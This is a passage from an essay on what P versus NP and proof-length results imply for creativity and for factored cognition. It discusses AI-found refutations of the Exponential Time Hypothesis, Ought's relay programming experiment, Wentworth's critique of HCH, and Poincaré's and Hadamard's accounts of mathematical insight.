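| Heuristica | Some NP problems are hard in the worst case, but all are easy on average | Hardly. Finding a hard question takes the teacher about as long as solving it takes Gauss |
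| Pessiland | Some NP problems are hard on average, but one-way functions don't exist | Yes, but the teacher can't produce the answer either |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key cryptography is impossible | Yes, and the teacher can then reveal the answer |
| Cryptomania | Public-key cryptography is possible | Yes, and the teacher can share the answer with a favourite pupil while Gauss listens |

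Heuristica is the problem case for the creativity reading. In that world P ≠ NP, but a program could solve nearly all the problems that any efficient process generates. If mathematicians are efficient processes, as Wigderson holds, these problems would include most of the questions they ask, provided the answers have short proofs. Aaronson's remark about Gauss would then be nearly true even though P ≠ NP. Online commerce relies on the assumption that we live in Cryptomania, but nobody has proved that we do. Even if we do, the hard problems used in cryptography might have little in common with ordinary theorems.

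A proof found in October 2026 shows how easily people generalise from one theorem to P versus NP. An OpenAI model proved in eight pages that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist. These are hypothetical exceptions to the expected behaviour of certain functions that number theorists use to study primes. Ben Green of Oxford then shortened the proof to five pages. As the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026), the number theorist Jared Duker Lichtman saw such proofs as a strong hint that P ≠ NP, because experts can check five pages in hours but had failed to find them for decades. Joshua Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that what mathematicians call "obvious" is always relative, and that many unsolved problems had turned out to be obvious to AI.

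Batson has the stronger argument here. Complexity theory classifies families of problems by how the work of solving them grows with problem size, and a single theorem has no such growth rate. A program that only prints Green's five pages would "find" the proof instantly. The episode is good evidence that people can miss a short proof for a very long time, but an existing machine could find it.

### Appreciation that is not a quick check

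Applying P versus NP to creativity also requires appreciation to be a fast, well-defined test, and often it isn't. Wigderson says he is "pushing our luck a bit" when he extends his thesis to the arts. He speculates that listeners who enjoy a sonata have evaluated it by some efficient process, which may differ from person to person. Nobody has written that process down as a program. If somebody did, and P = NP, an efficient algorithm could generate pieces that the program accepted, but the result might be either a sonata or noise that passed because of a flaw in the program.

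Some of the examples don't fit even where the goal is precise. Wigderson lists choosing a move in chess among the problems for which people have efficient criteria. Players have such criteria, but nobody knows of a short certificate that a move wins, because it must work against every possible reply. Aaronson's third example is that everyone who could recognise a good investment strategy would be Warren Buffett, but often the only convincing test of a strategy is to wait for the returns.

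This reading of P versus NP fits mathematics best, but only in part. A checker can establish only that a proof is valid. Someone has to give Gödel's machine the formula F, and its test doesn't distinguish a deep theorem from a true but pointless one. So even if P = NP, Ramanujan could not have used a fast proof-finder to learn which statements were worth proving.

### Polynomial does not mean practical

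Gödel asked about n and n² steps, but many polynomials grow much faster. Windows on Theory's *Reasons to care* (2013) considers SAT algorithms that take n^1000 steps, or 2^1000 times n. Either would mean that P = NP, but with only ten variables, the first would take 10^1000 steps and the second about 10^302. The post calls such an algorithm extremely unlikely, and says that finding one would probably attract huge investment in improving it.

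Lipton (2009), in *Why Believe That P=NP Is Impossible*, uses separate symbols for a usable proof that P = NP and one of no practical value. Existing cryptography would still be safe after a proof of the second kind. An exponential algorithm can also be fast in practice. For example, one that takes 1.001ⁿ steps needs only about 148 steps when n = 5,000.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

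In 1999 Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption stronger than P ≠ NP that many complexity theorists relied on for about 27 years. It concerns 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which the formula is a list of conditions, each saying that at least one of three variables or their negations is true. Trying every combination of truth values for n variables takes 2ⁿ trials. The hypothesis holds that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some constant c greater than zero, so a better algorithm might lower the exponent below n but never below cn.

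OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic published its own the next day in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). An AI model found the algorithm in each case, and both companies formalised their results in Lean. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). For a formula with n variables and m conditions, it is

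(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n · log log n / √(log n)).

The O stands for an unspecified constant. The factor log log n / √(log n), which multiplies n in the exponent, shrinks towards zero as n grows, which is enough to refute the hypothesis. But it shrinks very slowly. Ignoring the constant and taking logarithms to base 2, the factor is 1 for 65,536 variables, 0.75 for 2⁶⁴ variables and still 0.5 for 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) variables.

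In practice, the algorithm saves no work over exhaustive search. Using the parameters in OpenAI's paper, Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version with the stated running time tries every combination on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses (the individual conditions in the formula). No computer could store an input that large. Szeider's figure applies only to OpenAI's algorithm, and others have since simplified the argument. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (John D. Cook, 2026) describes an 18-page self-contained proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass.

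Even in theory, the result does little for other NP problems. Fortnow points out that it gives nothing new for the traveling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the saving disappears. Bernardo Subercaseaux observed that the method does give a general speed-up that depends on how many steps a simple kind of computer needs to check a certificate. For proofs, this beats trying every string only if the checker takes barely more steps than the proof has symbols, so unguided search for a proof remains hopeless.

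The refutation does weaken one reason for believing that P ≠ NP. Wigderson had said that the pragmatic reason to suspect it was the failed efforts of thousands of people over several decades. The same kind of failure had supported the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes a list that Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog with Fortnow, had drawn up two years earlier. He was more convinced by a further argument for P ≠ NP, which is that if SAT were in P, every other problem in NP would be too. He had no comparable argument for the Exponential Time Hypothesis, or for two other conjectured limits on how fast algorithms can be, which AI also refuted that autumn. He now suggests a weaker hypothesis, that for some c between 0 and 1 no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) steps.

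### How near is a proof?

P versus NP was still open in early December 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. In late November, Anthropic and OpenAI had both proved its algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. The result is about two similar calculations on a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a 2 × 2 table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can calculate a large table's determinant quickly using only additions and multiplications. As Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains, Anthropic proved that the permanent of an n × n table needs at least about 2^((log n)^(4/3)) such operations, up to a constant in the exponent. This grows faster than any polynomial in n.

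In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) said that the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis had lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, and that VP ≠ VNP had brought it back to 96%. On 24 November, the day of that post, OpenAI released a proof that no method can multiply large n × n matrices in substantially fewer than n^(9/4) operations. Aaronson had never expected such a result to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), he wrote that he felt "in my bones, for the first time ever" that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off.

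Fortnow also believes that P ≠ NP, but he doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he argues that nobody has a good approach. A proof would have to show that every efficient algorithm fails, including every setting of the weights in a neural network, and researchers don't understand why neural networks work as well as they do. He compares using language models on the problem to asking a crowd of cavemen to get to the moon. A reader replied that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research in months, and that the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres must once have looked as hopeless, since a proof had to rule out every possible arrangement.

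The November results partly support Aaronson, because they also rule out infinitely many methods at once. But they cover only methods built from arithmetic operations such as addition and multiplication, whereas a proof of P ≠ NP would have to cover everything a computer can do. Fortnow thinks that even with such a proof, SAT solvers and neural networks might work well on the problems people care about.

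## What does search cost when no worker sees the whole problem?

If P ≠ NP, that limits both a lone genius and a tree of workers. The tree may also lose something by dividing the work, and how much depends on how strongly the parts of the problem constrain each other.

Dividing a sum among workers doesn't increase the number of additions. A worker splits the list in half, asks two colleagues for the totals and adds them, and each colleague splits their half the same way. For 2²⁰ numbers, about a million, this takes 1,048,575 additions, the same number as one person adding them in a row. Sorting also divides well, because a worker can sort half of a list without knowing what is in the other half, and merging two sorted halves only takes comparisons between the numbers at the front of each.

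Minesweeper is harder to divide. The player works out which hidden squares contain mines from numbers that count the mines in neighbouring squares. Suppose one number shows that exactly one of squares A and B has a mine, another shows the same for B and C, and so on along a row. A worker who sees only the clue about A and B can't tell which of them has the mine, because that may depend on a clue at the far end of the row. The worker has to list the possible arrangements of mines along the border of their region. The subproblem is worth splitting off when this list is short. With 3 border squares it has up to 8 arrangements, but with 30 it can have about a billion.

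### A path of 1,024 steps

One can model the search for a derivation as a search for a path between states. Suppose each state takes 20 bits to describe, so there are 2²⁰ possible states. Suppose also that anyone can quickly check whether a single step is legal. The task is to find out whether a path of at most 1,024 legal steps leads from the starting state to the theorem.

In 1970 the computer scientist Walter Savitch published a method that does this with very little memory. Any such path has a midpoint at most 512 steps from either end. A worker tries each of the 2²⁰ states as the midpoint m, asking one colleague whether m is within 512 steps of the start and another whether the theorem is within 512 steps of m. The colleagues do the same with 256 steps, and so on down to single steps, which a worker checks directly.

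Each question fits into 44 bits, which hold two states and a number from 0 to 10 for the length of the path. The list of candidates is too long for one 15-minute session, but the worker can divide it among other workers. Apart from that, this is a standard example of factored cognition. Each of the ten levels multiplies the number of calls by 2 × 2²⁰, for two questions about each of 2²⁰ candidates, so the search takes about 2²¹⁰ calls, or 10⁶³. Skipping the second question whenever the answer to the first is no reduces this by at most a factor of 1,024.

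Even so, this is much better than following paths one step at a time and remembering nothing. With only two legal steps from each state, there could be 2¹⁰²⁴ routes to try.

If someone names the right midpoint each time, the workers need only 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,047 calls. They ask the same kinds of questions as before, but no longer have to guess which state to ask about. In a proof, the midpoint corresponds to a lemma.

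Shared memory also makes the search feasible. The workers record in a table every state they can reach in one step, then every new state they can reach from those, and so on, without exploring any state twice. The table has at most 2²⁰ entries, about a million. *Frontier Space-Time Algorithms Using Only Full Memory* (2026) gives the general trade-off for a network of n states. This breadth-first search takes time proportional to the number of possible steps and memory proportional to n. Savitch's method needs memory proportional only to (log n)², but its running time is n^O(log n), which grows faster than any polynomial.

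Nobody has proved that a search with so little memory must be this slow. In *A Space-space Trade-off for Directed st-Connectivity*, Edenhofer (2026) writes that Savitch's method is still the best known for small memory, and that either improving it or proving it optimal would be a major breakthrough. A polynomial-time method from 1998 needs somewhat less than one entry per state. Whether a polynomial-time method could use only n^0.99 entries, or any smaller power of n, is a long-standing open problem, and some researchers have conjectured that it is impossible.

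If every step is reversible, however, a suitable random walk through such a network is expected to reach any connected state in about n² steps, up to a constant, according to a result cited in *Connectivity in a New Bounded-Space Dynamic Model* (2026). A chain of workers could then find the theorem in roughly 2⁴⁰ steps by passing on only the current state. Rewriting an equation is often reversible, but inference in general isn't. For example, x = 2 implies x² = 4, but x² = 4 also allows x = −2.

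### How much memory do pointers restore?

Ought's pointers are enough to run the breadth-first search. One worker adds some states to the table and passes on a pointer to the new version. Workers who run at the same time can't see each other's additions, so a coordinator merges their tables after each round. Looking up a state is easy because its 20 bits can serve as its address. The worker uses the first bit to choose which of two pointers to open, the second bit to choose between the next two, and so on.

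Ought also proposed memoization. Before showing a question to a worker, the system checks whether another worker has already answered it, and if so reuses the answer. The midpoint search has only about 10 × 2⁴⁰ different questions above the level of single steps, so memoization cuts the work from 2²¹⁰ calls to about 2⁶⁴ look-ups. That is still far more than breadth-first search needs, but the saving doesn't require anyone to think of a better method.

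The workers can be very simple if a separate program keeps track of the search. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, analyse a model that can only determine whether a single step leads from one state to another. An ordinary program that calls this model repeatedly and keeps a list of visited states can solve the path problem in polynomial time. If a widely believed conjecture holds, a transformer (the usual architecture of language models) with a fixed number of layers cannot solve every case of this problem alone when the length of its written reasoning grows only with the logarithm of the size of the network of states.

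So pointers restore the missing memory when a state has 20 bits. But 20 bits is less than three characters of ordinary text, and a partly finished proof takes far more. The table shows the costs when each state has 200 bits, which is still only 25 characters.

| What the workers have | Cost with 20-bit states | Cost with 200-bit states |
|---|---|---|
| No midpoints and no shared memory | about 2²¹⁰ calls | about 2²⁰¹⁰ calls |
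| Memoized answers | about 2⁶⁴ look-ups | about 2⁶⁰⁴ look-ups |
| A table of visited states | up to 2²⁰ entries | up to 2²⁰⁰ entries |
| The right midpoints | 2,047 calls | 2,047 calls |

The search takes more computation because the workers lack both the lemma and memory. When the number of states is very large, only the lemma would greatly reduce that computation, because a table with 2²⁰⁰ entries, about 10⁶⁰, is impossible to store.

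The guess at the lemma can be imperfect. If a heuristic narrowed each list of midpoints to ten, including the right one, the search without shared memory would take about 20¹⁰, or 10¹³, calls. With two candidates per list, it would take about a million. In this model, the intuition the workers lack is the ability to narrow a list of 2²⁰⁰ candidates to a few.

### Proofs without lemmas

Naming midpoints makes the path easier to find, but the path still has 1,024 steps. A more general lemma can shorten the proof. Suppose a property holds for 0, and a rule says that whenever it holds for a number, it also holds for the next one. Proving that it holds for 1,024 one number at a time takes 1,024 applications of the rule. Applying the rule twice proves a lemma that takes the property from any x to x + 2, and applying that lemma twice proves another that takes it from x to x + 4. The tenth lemma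 reaches x + 1,024. Each of the ten lemmas takes two applications to prove, and applying the last one to 0 takes one more, for a total of 21.

Logicians call this use of a lemma a cut. In the 1930s Gerhard Gentzen proved that any proof in pure first-order logic can be rewritten without cuts. Cut-free proofs look ideal for factored cognition because every formula in them is a piece of the theorem, apart from the terms substituted for its variables. Workers who search backwards from the theorem can therefore take apart the statement they are given without having to invent new ones.

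The drawback is that proofs without cuts can be very long. In 1979 Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov independently found families of theorems whose cut-free proofs grow faster than 2ⁿ, 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, or any fixed number of repetitions of this pattern. Their length follows a tower of 2s that gets taller with n, and a tower of five 2s already equals 2^65536.

A tree of isolated workers also can't prove a lemma once and cite it many times. Suppose each of 30 lemmas uses the one before it twice. A proof that can refer back to earlier lines needs 31 statements, including the starting point. A tree-shaped proof has to derive each lemma again for every use, which takes 2³¹ − 1 statements, or about 2.1 billion.

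In some proof systems this is unavoidable. Resolution is a simple system for showing that a list of conditions is contradictory. It works by combining "x or A" and "not x or B" into "A or B", repeatedly, until this produces a contradiction. Eli Ben-Sasson, Impagliazzo and Wigderson found contradictory lists that Resolution can refute in a number of steps proportional to n, but whose tree-shaped refutations need about 2^(n/log n) steps, up to a constant in the exponent.

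In richer systems, such as the Hilbert-style proofs that a checker reads line by line, tree-shaped proofs of propositional tautologies are only polynomially longer than ordinary ones, because a single line can join all the earlier results with "and" and carry them forward. Workers do much the same when they pass on a pointer to their complete notes. They can therefore recover what they lose through isolation, as long as someone thought of the lemma they need and wrote it down.

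### Finding a short proof when one exists

Finding a short Resolution proof can be hard even when one exists. In 2019 Albert Atserias and Moritz Müller proved that, unless P = NP, no method can find a Resolution refutation for every contradictory formula in time polynomial in the size of the formula and the length of its shortest refutation. This also rules out fast methods that find refutations somewhat longer than the shortest.

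Their proof turns a satisfiability problem into a problem about finding proofs. According to *The Proof Analysis Problem for Constant-Depth Frege* (2026), they take a formula φ and construct a second formula, which asserts that φ has a Resolution refutation of length s. If φ is satisfiable, this assertion is false, and truth values that satisfy φ can be used to write a short refutation of the second formula. If φ is not satisfiable, no such short refutation exists. A fast proof-finder could therefore decide whether φ is satisfiable by whether it finds a short refutation. An algorithm can also extract satisfying truth values for φ from any short refutation of the second formula.

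Like P versus NP, this theorem is about worst cases and gives no advantage to a single mind. It also concerns only a weak proof system.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 does not affect these conclusions. The call counts in the midpoint model follow from arithmetic, and logicians proved the results about proof length without any unproven assumption. Atserias and Müller's theorem assumes only P ≠ NP, which is still open. The result about transformers depends on a different conjecture, which has not been refuted.

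Many sharper estimates for particular problems did depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of them survive in a slightly weaker form under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. Under this hypothesis, no algorithm solves satisfiability for formulas of length L in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps, for any constant ε above zero. The new algorithms don't contradict this, because they reduce the exponent by a factor that grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of L. For example, the Exponential Time Hypothesis ruled out finding a round trip through every point of a flat map of n points in 2^(o(√n)) steps, where o(√n) is any exponent that grows more slowly than √n. The Satisfiability Hypothesis is weaker but still rules out exponents such as n^0.49.

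### Programming in relay

The evidence from people is much less precise. Between September and November 2018, Ought ran an experiment in which each programmer worked on a problem for ten minutes and then handed it to someone who had never seen it. Goldhaber and Evans report in *Solving math problems by relay* that 103 volunteers started 40 puzzles from Project Euler, which require both mathematical insight and a working program. The volunteers solved four of them in 48 hours of total work.

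One player working alone would have needed an estimated 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle, so 48 hours would have been enough for 32 puzzles even at 90 minutes each. But the work was spread thinly, and 15 of the puzzles never had more than five players. Goldhaber and Evans ran no controlled comparison, and they thought players might have become more efficient with practice. Goldhaber later said that the puzzles, the teams or the software could have been to blame, and that there wasn't much to conclude about factored cognition.

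The way the relays failed is more informative than the number that failed. The players had shared memory, since each one received all the earlier notes and code, but they lacked time to read them. One player described opening ten-page documents with no clear next step, and sometimes spending the whole ten minutes reading. In the longest relay, which had 41 players, a one-line bug that mishandled a number's first digit remained at the end. In the midpoint model, a worker can use a state's bits to look up its entry in the table. Players had no such way to locate a bug, and the player who described the long documents pointed out that finding one often means understanding both the problem and the program.

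This player made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained task. On one puzzle about primes, the next step was to write a fast test for whether a number is prime, which took about ten minutes and didn't require understanding the rest of the puzzle. Other relays also had good handovers. On a puzzle called *Prize Strings*, players quickly built on each other's work and reached the right answer in three attempts. Producing self-contained tasks was the hard part, and the midpoint search also uses nearly all its calls on this.

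### Wentworth's objection

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thought the result was obvious in advance. In a deliberately one-sided rant in 2022, he described HCH as an infinite bureaucracy and argued that anyone who has worked at a company of more than a dozen people knows that humans are bad at dividing cognitive problems. A relay participant had told him that the shared notes were mostly useless. According to the participant, one person, usually the same one, would eventually ignore the notes and solve the whole puzzle in a single turn, but *Prize Strings* doesn't fit that account.

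Wentworth's broader evidence comes from ordinary business. An owner who wants a contract knows what the business needs, and a lawyer knows the law. Wentworth expects the two of them to write a worse contract than an owner who is also an expert in law, even though people have had centuries to close the gap and could make plenty of money by doing so. A commenter gave a reason from his experience in hardware design, where the best fix for a problem with a laser was sometimes to change an algorithm. Ten engineers could make such fixes because they constantly explained things to each other and developed overlapping knowledge. He thought a hundred engineers with a tenth of the time each would fail completely.

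Wei Dai, who is sceptical of HCH, replied that economists explain waste in organisations by people wanting different things, whereas the copies in HCH all want the same thing and work for free. Wentworth answered that he had worked at startups where about 20 people shared a goal and still had plenty of coordination problems. Another commenter agreed that information can be the bottleneck even among people who trust each other. During the pandemic, his household had spent hours every week negotiating which activities were safe. It saved most of that effort by letting each person do as they liked and pay the house a fixed price for the infection risk.

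Before anyone played, Rohin Shah predicted that a relay on a hard puzzle would take more than 50 times as long as one person, though he expected easier puzzles to be more manageable. He was still more optimistic than Wentworth about AI systems, because a company has to train every employee in its procedures, while designers could work out an elaborate protocol once and have every copy of a model follow it. Wentworth accepted this argument and added that, if so much depends on the protocol, proposals should include more detail about it and researchers should be testing it on people now.

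Shah also argued that the system's size makes it unlike any human organisation, since 100 rounds of amplification with two subquestions each approximate a tree of 2¹⁰⁰ workers. Judging by the midpoint model, adding workers probably won't help much on its own, because 2¹⁰⁰ is a tiny fraction of 2²¹⁰. A good protocol could help far more, as the shared table does.

Wentworth also worried that a huge tree would favour persuasive messages over true ones, because workers at each level would pass on whatever seemed most urgent. In formal mathematics, a checker would stop false lemmas from spreading this way, but it wouldn't stop useless ones.

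They disagreed less about small groups. Wentworth said that a small team of copies of himself would do far better than he does alone. His objection is strongest against the large trees with short turns that Ought's framework calls for.

### Choosing what to work on next

A single person also has very little working memory, but still solves problems whose parts constrain each other. In *Decompose, Deduce, and Dispose*, Cheyette, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how people do this, using Minesweeper boards of 49 squares with 12 to 19 left to solve.

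In the first experiment, 114 people had to solve the squares in a fixed order, which kept memory demands low on only half of the boards. Some participants could still see the squares they had attempted, with the correct answers, while for others these disappeared. People started better when the order kept memory demands low. Seeing earlier results made no significant difference at first, but as the game went on, people who couldn't see them became less accurate relative to those who could. A stored record and a good choice of subproblems both helped, as they do in the midpoint model.

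In the second experiment, 55 people chose their own order but could see only a 3 × 3 window, which they moved around the board. They got 92% of each board right on average, in about 141 seconds. Cheyette and colleagues compared their behaviour with a computer model that adds one clue at a time to a small subproblem. When the remaining possibilities are about to exceed its memory, the model can drop the subproblem and start another. The best-fitting version had 13.8 bits of memory. By the model's measure, this can hold any set of possibilities for four squares, but with five squares, even four remaining possibilities exceed it. A version with unlimited memory fitted far worse than any other.

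These results are encouraging for factored cognition, because a person with 13.8 bits of working memory isn't very different from a series of context-limited workers who share a board. The participants also found a workable order without knowing the solution. But Minesweeper makes choosing an order unusually easy, because the clues that constrain a square are next to it. A mathematician looking for a lemma has no such guide to where the relevant facts are.

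## What do mathematicians report about how they find proofs?

Some mathematicians find lemmas without an unusually good working memory. In *L'Invention Mathématique*, a 1908 lecture in Paris, Henri Poincaré admitted that he could not add without making mistakes. At chess he would reject a move as dangerous, look at several others, forget the danger and play the first move. He could still follow long mathematical arguments, which he put down to a feeling for the order of the steps. This feeling let him take in the whole argument at a glance, so he didn't have to remember each step separately.

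### The omnibus at Coutances

Most of the lecture is about where such arguments come from. Poincaré's example is his discovery of Fuchsian functions in about 1881. These functions keep the same value when certain transformations change their variable, much as the sine of an angle stays the same when one adds a full turn. For fifteen days he tried to prove that no such functions could exist, spending an hour or two each day trying many combinations without success. Then one evening he drank black coffee, which he didn't usually do, and couldn't sleep. He felt ideas collide until pairs of them locked together. By morning he had proved that one class of these functions does exist, and he needed only a few hours to write up the result.

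Next he deliberately worked out a formula for the functions, guided by an analogy with functions he already knew. He then left his home in Caen for a geological excursion and forgot about mathematics. At Coutances, as he stepped onto an omnibus, it occurred to him that the transformations he had been using were identical to those of non-Euclidean geometry, in which Euclid's rule about parallel lines fails. He had no time to check this and went on with a conversation, but he felt certain. He verified it when he got home.

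Two more ideas came to Poincaré the same way. After failing at some arithmetic problems that seemed unrelated to his work on Fuchsian functions, he went to the seaside, and on a clifftop walk he realised that the problems involved the same geometry. This showed him that there were more Fuchsian functions than he had found. He attacked them systematically and overcame every difficulty except one, whose solution came to him in the street during his military service.

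### A sieve for combinations

Poincaré argued that anyone can combine known mathematical ideas in new ways, but nearly all the combinations are useless, so inventing means choosing. He preferred to think that the unconscious mind forms great numbers of combinations blindly, and that only those that appeal to a mathematician's sense of beauty reach consciousness. He was reluctant to accept the alternative, that the unconscious has better judgement than the conscious mind and forms only promising combinations. He thought a sense of beauty can pick out useful combinations because a harmonious arrangement often points to a general law. As evidence, he said that when a sudden idea turned out to be false, it was almost always one that would have been elegant if true.

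Poincaré thought that even the unconscious could not form every combination, and that a small random sample would probably miss the good one. He proposed that the mathematician selects the ideas to be combined during the earlier days of conscious work. He compared ideas to hooked atoms hanging on a wall. Working on a problem unhooks the ideas that seem relevant, and they keep moving after the work stops. Only moving ideas form new combinations, so every new combination includes at least one of them.

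Suppose there are 1,000 ideas, which form 499,500 pairs. If conscious work has picked out ten of the ideas, only 9,945 pairs include at least one of the ten. Poincaré's idea at Coutances was a pair of this kind, since it joined the transformations he had been studying to a geometry he already knew. But there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten ideas out of 1,000, and requiring at least one of them to come from the selected ten reduces this only about tenfold. The theory is therefore plausible for ideas that join two or three things. It can't explain how anyone finds a long proof in a single flash, but Poincaré didn't claim that anyone does. He said that unconscious work never produces the result of a long calculation, only a starting point for one.

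### Hadamard's inquiry

The French mathematician Jacques Hadamard built on Poincaré's lecture in *The Psychology of Invention in the Mathematical Field* (1945), which divides discovery into four stages. Preparation is the conscious work that seems to fail, incubation is the period when the mathematician has put the problem aside, and illumination is the sudden idea. Verification is the conscious work of checking the idea and stating it exactly. Hadamard took the terms "incubation" and "illumination" from Graham Wallas's *The Art of Thought* (1926), which also drew on Poincaré.

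Stating the idea exactly also lets the work continue. Hadamard thought that each stage of research has to connect to the next through a precise intermediate result, which he called a "relay-result". For example, Newton showed that the sun attracts each planet with a force that falls off with the square of the distance. To identify this force with the one that makes an apple fall, he also needed to know that the constant in the formula is the same for every planet, and he could not have learned that from a vague idea of attraction.

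Relay-results suit factored cognition because one worker can send them to another. But Hadamard could not resume the rest of his own work after a break. While calculating, he left equations unfinished and arranged them oddly on the page, and the arrangement meant something to him as long as he kept looking at it. If he came back the next day, the page was "dead", and he usually threw it away and began again. Only the formulas he had fully verified were still useful. The programmers in Ought's relay had the same trouble using notes left by strangers.

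Hadamard also asked mathematicians born or living in America what they were aware of when they worked. Nearly all of them reported vague images rather than words or algebraic symbols. The exceptions included George Birkhoff, who pictured the symbols, and George Pólya, who found that a well-chosen word could help him reach the decisive idea. Albert Einstein replied that words seemed to play no part in his thinking. He combined images, mostly visual and sometimes muscular, and had to search laboriously for words afterwards.

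Hadamard described his own images for Euclid's proof that there is always another prime, starting with the primes up to 11. He saw these primes as a confused mass, their product as a point some way off, and the product plus one as a second point just beyond the first. The new prime was somewhere between the mass and the first point. Nothing in this picture concerns divisibility, so a worker who received it in a message couldn't use it. It reminded Hadamard how the steps fit together. But the steps are easy to write down, so his use of images doesn't show that the argument can't be divided among workers.

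### How far to trust the reports

Poincaré was describing events from about 27 years earlier. Gilhooly (2016), in *Incubation and Intuition in Creative Problem Solving*, finds this curious, because Poincaré was still an active researcher and could have described something recent. Gilhooly adds that similar stories about Coleridge, Mozart and the chemist August Kekulé have proved false. Hadamard had repeated the Mozart story, quoting at length from a letter Mozart supposedly wrote.

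An earlier record gives Poincaré's account some support. Miller, in *Cultures of Creativity*, compares the account with interviews and tests that the psychologist Édouard Toulouse carried out in 1897. Poincaré had told Toulouse that he began papers without knowing where they would end, often dropped a subject and returned to it later, and assumed that his unconscious kept working on it in between. So he probably didn't make up the account for the lecture. But the record is not independent evidence that his unconscious worked on these subjects, because Toulouse could record only what Poincaré believed about it.

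Selection is a more serious problem. Mathematicians can more easily remember an idea they had while boarding an omnibus than one they had at a desk, and nobody records the journeys on which they had no ideas. Hadamard criticised an earlier survey, by the journal *L'Enseignement Mathématique*, for asking mathematicians about their successes but not their failures. He also complained that most of the replies came from people whose names had since been forgotten. He relied instead on a few great mathematicians, which made the sample even less typical.

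He did describe his own failures, and some suggest that long immersion can do harm. At the start of his career he found a formula that leads almost immediately to one of his main later results. He was so focused on a different theorem that he didn't notice, and he reached the result four years later by a much more complicated route. Someone who came to the formula fresh might have seen the connection at once.

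Some researchers have avoided relying on mathematicians' memories by watching them work. Tabatabaeian and colleagues (2025), in *An information-theoretic foreshadowing of mathematicians’ sudden insights*, filmed mathematicians alone at blackboards working on problems from the Putnam competition, a very hard undergraduate contest. They recorded 4,653 shifts of attention between parts of the board over 14 sessions, and found that the shifts became less predictable before a sudden insight. The sample was only six mathematicians, according to Times Higher Education's *Scientists show signs of ‘eureka moments’ before they happen* (2025). Scientific American points out that the cause of the change is also unclear. An idea that was already forming may have led the mathematicians to connect distant parts of the board, or they may have become frustrated and looked for connections until one worked.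 If they were looking for connections, part of the search took place on the board, where a colleague could have joined in.

Non-experts also report sudden insight. In *Now I Get It!*, Barot, Chevalier and colleagues (2024) taught 56 people what "straight" means on a curved surface such as a sphere. Thirty-four reported a Eureka moment, and these reports were associated with real learning. The participants had just had lessons introducing the concept, so a flash of understanding doesn't show that nobody could have explained the idea in pieces.

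### Experiments on setting a problem aside

In a typical incubation experiment, one group works on a problem, does an unrelated task for a while and then returns to the problem. A control group spends the same total time on the problem without a break. Sio and Ormerod (2009), in *Does incubation enhance problem solving?*, combined the results of such experiments and found that breaks help. Gilhooly reports that they covered 117 studies, with an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, about 61% of people who take a break do better than the average person who doesn't.

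The benefit of taking a break was greatest for open-ended tasks, such as thinking of new uses for a brick. It was smaller for puzzles that require seeing a problem in a new way, though solving these is more like finding a proof. Working longer before the break increased the benefit, as Poincaré would have expected, while a demanding task during the break reduced it. For word puzzles, an easy task during the break helped more than rest did.

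Two teams found evidence against the simplest explanation, that people keep thinking about the problem during the break. If they did, they should do worse at the task they are given during the break, but Gilhooly and his colleagues found that people with a problem to return to solved anagrams and rotated shapes in their heads at least as well as people without one. In another team's study, people who thought about the problem more often during the break did neither better nor worse afterwards.

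Breaks may also help people forget a wrong approach. In one experiment, people given misleading hints were more likely to solve a word problem after a break if they had forgotten the hint, and longer breaks made forgetting more likely. Hadamard accepted that forgetting could explain some discoveries made after months away from a problem. He rejected this explanation for Poincaré's discovery at Coutances, because a person who has forgotten a wrong approach still has to start work again to find the right one, and Poincaré was chatting with a companion when the idea came.

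Forgetting also doesn't explain why a break helps people who haven't started on a problem. In these experiments, people read the instructions and go straight to an unrelated task, so they have no wrong approach to forget. When the problem was to find new uses for objects, they did better than people who took a break partway through or took none. A spatial task during the break helped more with a verbal problem, and a verbal task helped more with a spatial one. This may be because unconscious work on a problem needs the same mental resources as conscious work.

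Gilhooly concludes that the most likely explanation is unconscious work through spreading activation. Thinking of one idea makes related ideas slightly more active, and these activate others in turn. If the goal also stays faintly active, a combination connected to it can gain enough activation to become conscious. This would select combinations as Poincaré's sieve does, but without a special sense of beauty. Spreading activation should matter most when the answer is far from the starting ideas. This fits the result stated in the title of a study of sleep and problem solving by Sio, Monaghan and Ormerod (2012), *Sleep on it, but only if it is difficult*.

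Much of the evidence for unconscious work comes from Gilhooly's own laboratory, and he says his account applies best to fairly small tasks. The experiments may not concern what Poincaré described. Poincaré said his sudden ideas came only after days of deliberate effort, whereas people in the experiments who were thinking of uses for a brick benefited from a break before they had made any effort.

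### From hidden to indivisible

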